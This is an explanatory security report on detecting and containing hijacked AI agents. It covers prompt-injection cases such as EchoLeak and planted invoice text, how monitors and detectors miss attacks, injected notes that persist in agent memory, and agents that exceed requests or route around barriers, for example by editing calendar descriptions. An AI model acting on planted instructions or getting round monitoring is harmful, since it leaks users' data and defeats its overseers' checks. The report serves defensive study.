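A baseline works if normal activity stays much the same, which is why the 2024 guidance calls for automated accounts to be predictable. A backup program that copies the same folders at 2 a.m. every day is easily predictable enough, but an AI office assistant that checks invoices before lunch and plans a business trip afterwards is not.

Activity outside working hours is also weak evidence of an intrusion when agents run the tools. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their work in the morning. A burst of activity at 3 a.m. that would be suspicious from an accountant's login is expected from Nuro's agents.

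The model also changes, and a different version may choose other tools for the same request. The customer doesn't always control when this happens, as when Anthropic's service passed requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model. CISA already tells defenders to check regularly that events still reach the central store and still trigger alerts, because software updates can break both. A change of model is also a reason to rebuild an agent's baseline.

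#### How much identical requests vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other and computed

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer list.

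If one run searches, reads and emails while another only searches and emails, their tool lists differ by one edit out of a possible three, so the similarity is 0.67. Across all tasks and models, this similarity averaged 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools varied more, with an average overlap between two runs of 0.69, where 1 means identical. The overlap fell to 0.52 for vague requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

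The models tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the test also repeated each request word for word, which real users don't do. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) adds that small differences in what tools return can make two runs diverge even when the model doesn't choose its words at random.

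Together with Zavrak's results, this complicates building a baseline. The order of tools is the steadiest part of an agent's behaviour, but tool names and the other outward features were weak indicators of whether a session was under attack. Arguments and responses were much better indicators, but arguments vary a great deal in harmless runs. Yagubyan found that this variation had no clear effect on whether the agent completed its task, so an alarm triggered whenever arguments looked new would mostly interrupt legitimate work.

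#### 5,000 false alerts a day

Suppose a company has 500 agents that each make 10,000 tool calls a day, and a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless calls. The agents make 5 million calls a day, so the detector produces 5,000 false alerts. At five minutes per alert, checking them would take 417 hours, or more than 50 people working eight-hour days.

If an attack accounts for 20 of the day's calls and the detector flags 18 of them, only about one alert in 280 is real. To keep false alerts to 50 a day, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one harmless call in 100,000.

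Judging whole sessions instead of single calls can reduce false alerts. At 200 calls per session, the company has 25,000 sessions a day, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 25 false alerts a day. But a detector that waits for the end of a session can't stop anything that happens during it, and published session detectors have false-alarm rates far above 0.1%.

#### What the detectors achieve

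Zavrak's best detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones, which would mean about 1,800 false alerts a day at the invented company. The share of alerts that are real depends on how common attacks are. If a is the share of sessions under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = a × d ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f).

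About 21% of this detector's alerts would be real if attacks occurred in 2% of sessions, but only about 1.3% would be if they occurred in 0.1%. The headline score doesn't reflect this high share of false alerts when attacks are rare, because attacks made up 86% of Zavrak's sessions.

That imbalance is common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sessions, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. They then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work, and calculated how the detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were under attack.

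| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model using tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Small neural network that also reads the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |

The statistical model would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were real fell to 3.9% if all the harmless sessions resembled attacks, and rose to 11.7% if none did. A vendor could honestly report any of these figures for the same product, so a buyer needs to know which harmless sessions the vendor used.

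Some detectors did far better because they learned quirks of the benchmark's wording. One that learned which words occur in attacked sessions scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. The program that generated those sessions had put "2026" in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models, the same kind of detector scored 0.996 after training there. Five stock phrases occurred in nearly every successful attack and in no harmless run. When trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, the detector scored 0.52. None of the detectors trained on one benchmark and tested on the other did better than chance.

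New tools caused a similar failure. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the neural network, to imitate an agent whose tools are all new, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A company that connects its assistant to a new accounting system might therefore get many false alarms. A version trained with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-alarm rate between about 5% and 7%, but it still became worse at telling attacks from normal work.

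*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that detectors that look for injected text can pass the usual test by tracking how far a conversation has got and how much text the agent has just read. It recommends training them on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless text that resembles an attack, which would be sensible for most of the detectors described here.

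#### What is left of baselines

Baselines fail most completely for the Hugging Face agents, because their assigned work was attacking software. An agent that only sorts tickets is much easier to monitor, because its owner can list the few tools it needs and flag the use of any others.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares each tool call with known legitimate runs and records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. In the ServiceNow test, a check of this kind might have detected that a stranger's text determined which protected ticket the agent would read. The method needs good examples of legitimate work, so it suits agents with a fixed set of tasks better than general assistants.

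A useful baseline for the general assistant has to be specific to the kind of task and the version of the model, and the organisation has to test it on its own traffic. This takes a lot of maintenance, and the baseline will still raise many false alarms. Baselines are worth having as one signal among several, but organisations can't rely on them as heavily as the 2024 guidance suggests.

### Anomaly detection on users and accounts

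Looking for unusual user behavior relies on an attacker acting differently from the account's owner. It still works for GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters cases, where the intruders used stolen credentials. An attacker's agent may be easier to spot than a person, since few administrators issue 1,500 commands an hour. The method also exposed the Hugging Face agents, though late.

EchoLeak breaks the method because comparing the employee's behaviour with last month's would have shown nothing unusual.

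It is better to compare an agent's actions with what its user asked for. Meta's AlignmentCheck does this by giving a language model the request and the agent's actions so far, and asking whether the latest action serves some other goal. It doesn't show the model what the tools returned, so the model never reads the text planted there. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on the AgentDojo sessions with two models as the judge.

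| Judge | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts, if 2% of sessions are under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

This is much better than the detectors trained on AgentDrift, which all performed near chance on the same sessions. A judge that checks whether an action fits the request doesn't need to have seen the tools or the company before. But Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck, which may have inflated the result, and on AgentDrift the Claude judge wrongly flagged 31.3% of the sessions that weren't hijacked. An organisation would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own work before relying on such a judge.

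Anthropic uses the same idea in its coding agent, where a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags.

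| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond what the user had authorised that got through, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out that got through, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false-alarm figure is more useful than most because it comes from real work. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier. After improvements, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

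Comparing actions with requests depends on an honest request, a weakness that more training can't fully remove. In SearchLeak, the attacker wrote the request, so a harmful action would have matched it. At OpenAI, the request was honest but called for an attack on software, so the monitor has to judge how far the agent may go. An employee who tells an agent to "sort out the backlog" creates a milder version of the same problem.

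### Known command patterns and indicators of compromise

Searching for known traces relies on an attack looking the same each time. The Nx attack defeats this method because the same request led to different searches on different machines. A defender could list the commands run on one victim's machine and still miss the attack on the next. Lists of file hashes have the same weakness against malware that agents keep rebuilding.

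The conventional parts of the attacks are still easy to detect. Nx's malicious package versions were the same for everyone who installed them, so a company could search for them by name and version number. GTG-1002 used widely available testing tools, which existing products detect. Command patterns also remain useful when an agent gets a command line, because it still has to call the same backup feature to copy an account database. But defenders can't assume that nothing happened because a search found nothing.

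Defenders can also give an agent decoy tools that no legitimate task needs, as *AgentShield* (2026) does. If the agent uses one, that is a sign that something has diverted it, so defenders don't have to define normal behaviour. AgentShield combines the decoys with other checks. In tests on AgentDojo, it caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It flagged only about a quarter to a third of all attempts, but most of the rest had failed.

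The 485 normal runs, all on GPT-4o-mini, produced no false alarms. That is the best false-alarm result among these studies, but 485 runs are too few to show that the rate is negligible. If the true rate were 0.6%, a test of 485 runs would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty, while 25,000 sessions a day would produce about 150 false alerts a day. Both models are also old, and further tests are needed to show whether a newer model might use a decoy while exploring or avoid one that looks out of place.

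### Manual hunting

Hunters need time to prevent a theft, and the ShinyHunters cases show that they may have little. They also need an amount of evidence that people can read, and the Hugging Face transcripts were too long for the investigators to read themselves. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for studying recorded agent sessions, starts from the premise that having either people or a language model review every session costs too much.

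Software can help people decide which agent actions to review. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent runs, such as one model's runs on several benchmarks, and points reviewers to actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. Reviewers don't have to describe the misbehaviour beforehand. A company could also use this method to check a model update by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and having someone read what changed. If the agents in every group all do the same wrong thing, the comparison reveals little.

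People also tire of watching agents. In the study behind Anthropic's decision to make its classifier the default, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed.

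The study is a good reason not to treat a person watching a stream of agent activity as a detection method, though Anthropic has an interest in the result. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code, and a professional threat hunter following up a suspicion is doing a different job from someone clicking through prompts.

Threat hunting is still the right way to find spies who stay for months and to find out what a thief took. An investigator with a full transcript of the victim's own agent may be able to determine what was taken better than one who has only a human intruder's commands.

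### Recording, replaying and pausing agents

An organisation can record everything its own agents read and do, and often their written reasoning too. Few employees would accept such monitoring, and no log could record what they were thinking. Most of the false-alarm rates in the published studies come from detectors that use only part of this record.

Investigators can also replay a session. If an agent behaved oddly after reading 50 documents, they can rerun the task without the suspicious one and see whether the behaviour stops. This requires many runs, a safe copy of the tools and access to the same model, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked. Where possible, replay gives better evidence of cause than any interview with an employee.

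*TraceDance* turns recorded sessions into tests for behaviour a user describes in ordinary language. On average, models passed 67.9% of tests that required only a correctly formed tool call, but 8.1% of those that required the model to check something before continuing. A company could use tests like these to find a weakness in its agents before an attacker does.

Pausing may be the most useful of the three. Locking an employee's account by mistake wastes a morning and causes resentment, so security teams hesitate to do it, but an agent can wait while something checks its next step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend behavioural baselines for agents, and suggest that an anomaly could trigger a pause as well as an alert. In July 2026 the Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt agents.

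In the false-alarm example, the 5,000 false alerts come to ten per agent per day. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* estimates that an automatic second check takes about a second, so each agent would lose about ten seconds a day. Anthropic's second stage cleared about 95% of its first stage's false alarms, and at that rate about 235 of the 5,000 would be left. People could review that many, or the system could send most of them back to the agent, as Anthropic's does. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue, and the system stops it and turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

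A second check also lets some real attacks through. In Anthropic's tests, it nearly tripled the share of unauthorised actions that were missed. A company can choose a stricter setting for an agent that handles payments than for one that formats documents. It could hardly do this with a security team reading 5,000 alerts.

Only whoever runs the agent can do any of this. Hugging Face had to detect OpenAI's agents from what they did on its servers and then cut off their access.

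## Which methods of prevention and containment still hold

An organisation can limit the damage from an attack without noticing it. Besides detection, the 2024 guidance covers which programs may run, how people sign in, what each account can reach and how to remove an intruder. On the whole, this advice carries over to agents better than the advice on detection does.

### Approved programs and strong logins

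Allowlisting still works against custom malware, including malware that agents keep rebuilding. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, the ServiceNow test or the AI search in the Nx attack, because the harm came from an assistant that the organisation or its staff had chosen to use. An agent with a command line can also write new programs, so approving a scripting tool for it means approving every script it writes.

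The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions for agents, and checking regularly that they are still secure. This suits tools installed on an organisation's own machines, where someone can inspect one version and keep it. But Anthropic (2026) points out in a submission to NIST that whoever runs a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it, and the agent can't detect the change.

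Strong authentication has similar limits. A second factor that resists phishing still stops many intruders who have a stolen password, whether the intruder is a person or an agent. It doesn't stop someone who steals a token after the login, as in the ShinyHunters cases. A token that expires when the job ends is less useful to a thief, though. Strong authentication also doesn't protect against text planted to mislead an agent, because the misled agent still passes every identity check.

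### Two permitted tools

Suppose a company lets its assistant read the staff leave calendar to schedule meetings and post to the company's public events page. Both permissions are reasonable, but if the assistant copies the calendar to the events page, strangers can see which employees are away from home. A check on either tool alone would not catch this.

The company could forbid that particular combination, but there are too many to consider one by one. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks give the agent 33 tools on average and take about seven steps. Choosing from 33 tools at each of seven steps allows about 43 billion sequences. Most would be pointless, but nobody could review even the plausible ones in advance.

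Forbidding combinations of tools can also block legitimate work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to put the raw invoice rows in the auditor's file instead. The agent is allowed to write files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the final email passes every check. A rule against writing a file and then emailing it would stop this leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending a file of totals, as the user asked.

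The rule therefore has to follow the data into new files. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what each new file came from and checks the pending action against the user's restriction. Knowing where a file came from isn't enough, because the totals come from the same invoice rows, so the monitor also has to establish what the agent did to those rows. It detected 89.2% of 120 actions that would have broken the user's rules. When it could block actions, the share of harmful ones that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

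### Permissions, separation and outgoing traffic

Least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its work requires, still works well when an AI agent runs the tools. It can limit what an agent does with a tool as well as which tools it has. As Anthropic notes, an agent that reads email may not need access to all of it, and one that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay just anyone. In the ServiceNow test, the agents could not have disclosed other tickets if they had been able to open only the one they were sorting. If software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit an approval that should have lapsed, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking every request.

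Narrow permissions can still leave an agent ways to do unwanted things, because an administrator can only block the routes they have thought of. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. In two hypothetical examples from Anthropic, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, and an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters.

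Network segmentation still limits what an attacker's agent can reach, although the agent may quickly look for another way round, as the one in Argentina did. An organisation can undo this separation by connecting one of its own agents to systems on both sides. Text in a mailbox can then affect the accounts system without a direct connection between them. The 2026 guidance recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. The separation also needs testing, since OpenAI's agents found a way around theirs.

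Limits on outgoing traffic can hold even when the model is completely misled. In 2024 CISA and its partners advised letting servers that need the internet reach only essential destinations, and warned against approving a whole service provider when a few addresses would be enough. But the Nx malware sent stolen data to GitHub, which programmers need, and in the main ServiceNow test the data never left the company's system. EchoLeak got past restrictions on what Copilot's answers could connect to. A list of approved destinations should therefore be short, and whoever maintains it should check whether an outsider could read what arrives at each one.

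### Why a password reset doesn't remove planted text

If an intruder has controlled an administrator's account, CISA tells defenders to replace certificates and reset the credentials of every account the intruder could reach from it. The Windows krbtgt account needs two resets because the system also stores its previous password. Defenders then check routers and firewalls for altered settings. Most of these steps make the stolen secrets useless, so they would work just as well against an agent using stolen credentials.

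An attacker who plants an email doesn't need stolen credentials, so changing the employee's password doesn't remove the threat. The email stays in the mailbox, and the assistant may retrieve it again in the next session. A planted help-desk ticket or shared document persists in the same way.

Agent memory makes the problem worse. Many agents save notes between tasks, such as a user's preferences or a summary of a document, and an agent that reads planted text may save some version of it. Anthropic warns that the agent can keep acting on such a note long after the planted text is gone. A filter on incoming text won't catch the note, because it is already in memory. The Frontier Model Forum adds that stored instructions can spread to other agents. Anthropic bases its warning on its own research and red-teaming rather than on observed attacks, so it isn't clear how often this happens outside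 tests.

Removing the text is a separate job from resetting credentials. Investigators have to find the original and then look for copies in the agent's notes, in documents it has written, and in the memory of other agents it worked with. A search for the original wording could easily miss a summary. Restoring the agent's memory from a copy saved before it first read the text is safer, but this requires saved copies and a reliable date for that first reading. It also deletes any useful notes made since. If the original is still in the mailbox, the agent may save it again.

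An organisation can reduce the work of containment by keeping sessions separate, so that nothing carries over from one task to the next, but the agent then also loses information its user wanted it to keep. Credentials may still need resetting, since a misled agent could have disclosed any it had access to.

### What the May 2026 guidance changes

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies' advice on agents. The advice covers five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and difficulty in tracing who or what was responsible (NSA, 2026).

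The 2024 guidance recommended predictable automated accounts. The agencies now advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

| Subject | 2024 guidance | May 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and tools | Approved programs for each business role | Approved tools and versions for agents, with regular checks |
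| Identity | A second factor that resists phishing | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent, with new proof before every privileged call |
| Permissions | Least privilege, with elevated rights only when needed | The same, with a check on every request and no power for agents to change their own rights |
| Separation | Network segments | Isolated domains for high-risk agents and separate agents for different functions |
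| Outgoing traffic | Essential destinations only | Human approval where an error would be costly |
| Normal behaviour | Predictable automated accounts, with alerts on departures | Unexpected behaviour assumed, with agents stopping and asking when uncertain |
| Recovery | Credential resets and checks on network devices | A return to a known-good version, and rehearsed procedures for a compromised agent |

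The new guidance supplements the old. The agencies regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. They also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be less risky than automating it.

Reversibility helps when an agent changes something, such as a customer record, because someone can restore the earlier version if the system kept it. It doesn't help once the agent has sent the record to a stranger. EchoLeak only disclosed data, so reversing the agent's actions would not have helped, and the guidance is right to pair reversibility with containment. Neither document includes a step for finding and deleting planted text. The closest step is the return to a known-good version, which would leave a planted email in the mailbox.

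The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that searches an employee's mailbox. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. They list dozens of practices without ranking them or estimating how much each one helps, which leaves a small organisation with little idea where to start.

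### Keeping three things apart

One way to limit the harm from a misled agent is never to give it private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders at the same time. Willison saw this combination in EchoLeak. An agent without private data has nothing valuable to leak, and one that can't communicate with outsiders can't send them what it finds. If an agent has both private data and a way to communicate with outsiders, the remaining option is to keep untrusted text away from it.

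The Frontier Model Forum applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant's owner could let it read only messages from trusted senders, give it access to only part of the inbox, or let it write only to approved recipients. Each option makes the assistant less useful. For example, a salesperson's assistant that can't read messages from strangers would miss new customers.

The Forum doesn't measure the benefits or the drawbacks. Li and colleagues ran the nearest available test, on Tool Filter, which removes tools that the user's request doesn't seem to need. Tool Filter lost much of its usefulness on *AgentDyn*, where an agent often learns only halfway through a task which tool it needs. It chooses the tools automatically from each request, so a person who knows the job might choose better.

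The rule must also cover everything the agent is connected to. In the ServiceNow test, one agent read the planted text and another had access to the protected ticket. Memory can also bring the three together over time, if an agent saves a stranger's text one day and opens private files the next. The rule is mainly about theft, and an agent that can't communicate with outsiders can still delete a file.

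*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends a stricter rule that covers this case: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which turns a user's request into a program, is designed to meet that standard while still letting the agent act. It uses two models. The first receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the program. The second reads untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program.

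In the example of the employee who wanted a summary of unpaid invoices sent to the finance team, the first model writes the steps and names the recipient before either model has read an invoice. The second model, which reads the supplier's planted sentence, cannot send anything, and the program has no step that sends anything to the supplier's address. The planted sentence could still make the summary wrong, or affect which of several steps the program takes if the first model made that choice depend on an invoice's contents. CaMeL can limit this kind of interference by adding rules about which data may go where.

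*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design without those extra rules on teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
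| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The remaining successful attacks all occurred when one agent handed work to another. In a separate demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, the user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator put the summary, which included planted text from a database, into its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues then changed the design so that agents pass data to each other separately from instructions, and none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded.

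On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The change for teams of agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

CaMeL had large drawbacks for strong models in these tests and added little protection, since they resisted nearly all the attacks without it. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a trained attacker did much better in Anthropic's September tests. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so better wording shouldn't defeat it.

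Open-ended tasks are harder for this design because the plan is written before the agent knows what it will find. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in the widely used AgentDojo benchmark require the agent to change its plan, according to Li and colleagues, whereas every *AgentDyn* task does. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no *AgentDyn* tasks with any model it tested, and that no attacks succeeded. An agent that can't complete its tasks may also be unable to carry out an attack, so an attack success rate of zero means little without a task completion rate. The same caution applies to *PlanGuard* (2026), a related design that let no attacks through on a benchmark of single-step tasks.

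*AgentDyn* also includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. Two filters meant to detect injected instructions blocked so many of the helpful ones that the agent became almost useless. The models in these tests date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may plan better.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the agent may change its plan as it works, but a second model has to approve each change. The second model sees a structured description of the change instead of the untrusted text that prompted it, so an attacker has less opportunity to mislead that model. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test the proposal.

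### Asking a person

Software can block an action until a person approves it, which protects against a misled agent if that person can recognise the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which steps need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who can mislead the agent might also get it to skip approval.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the information in an approval request matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

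| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

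Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts seems to have helped too, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as with the log.

Real reviewers would probably do worse than the volunteers, who made only 12 decisions. A coding agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session, and nearly all of those requests are harmless. Anthropic's testers grew less careful as their sessions went on. With the better screens, which take 33 seconds per approval, 300 approvals would take two and three-quarter hours.

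Many people turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes damage. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the overall direction of the work, which is reasonable for a coding task but too slow to stop a theft that takes seconds.

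Fewer and better approval requests would help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling the user whether an action can be undone. Anthropic favours showing people a plan before the agent starts, but accepts that this works only if the plan is short enough to read. A plan also can't show the effect of text the agent hasn't read yet, so a payment or a message to an outsider may still need its own approval.

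### Is ordinary access control enough?

The case for relying on ordinary access control is that it would have prevented or reduced much of the harm in these cases. ServiceNow's agents used an administrator's rights to sort a ticket, and TrendAI's database agents could read and change far more than their tasks required. Existing kinds of defence could have addressed both problems. The six agencies come closest to this position, since they want organisations to extend their existing frameworks and never grant agents broad or unrestricted access. But they don't claim that permissions are enough, and they recommend many other safeguards.

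The opposing argument is that useful agents can't be restricted so tightly. Anthropic agrees that an agent built for one workflow can have narrow permissions, but argues that one meant for any task "needs broader reach by design". Xiang and colleagues give the example of debugging, where nobody knows in advance which files the agent will have to read or run, so a fixed policy would either stop the work or allow too much. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* says that general-purpose agents built on current models probably can't offer any reliable guarantees.

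Each side's position suits its circumstances. Anthropic sells general-purpose agents, while the agencies are responsible for security and don't lose money when a company automates less. They disagree more about which agents are worth deploying than about access control. Strict permissions are practical if an organisation uses agents only for low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, but they are much harder to write when an agent's job is to do whatever an employee asks.

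EchoLeak is the best evidence that permissions alone aren't enough for a general assistant, because Copilot needed access to both the mailbox and the files to do its job. Stricter permissions would have made it safer but much less useful. For an agent that sorts tickets, though, the agencies' approach would prevent most of the harm without making the agent much less useful.

The disagreement is partly about how much usefulness an organisation must give up, which researchers can measure. CaMeL reduced the usefulness of the strongest models less than that of the others, which supports the agencies' position, but its failure on *AgentDyn* supports their critics. Testing the models of late 2026 on open-ended tasks, with these restrictions in place and attackers who adapt to them, would show whether the loss is still shrinking.
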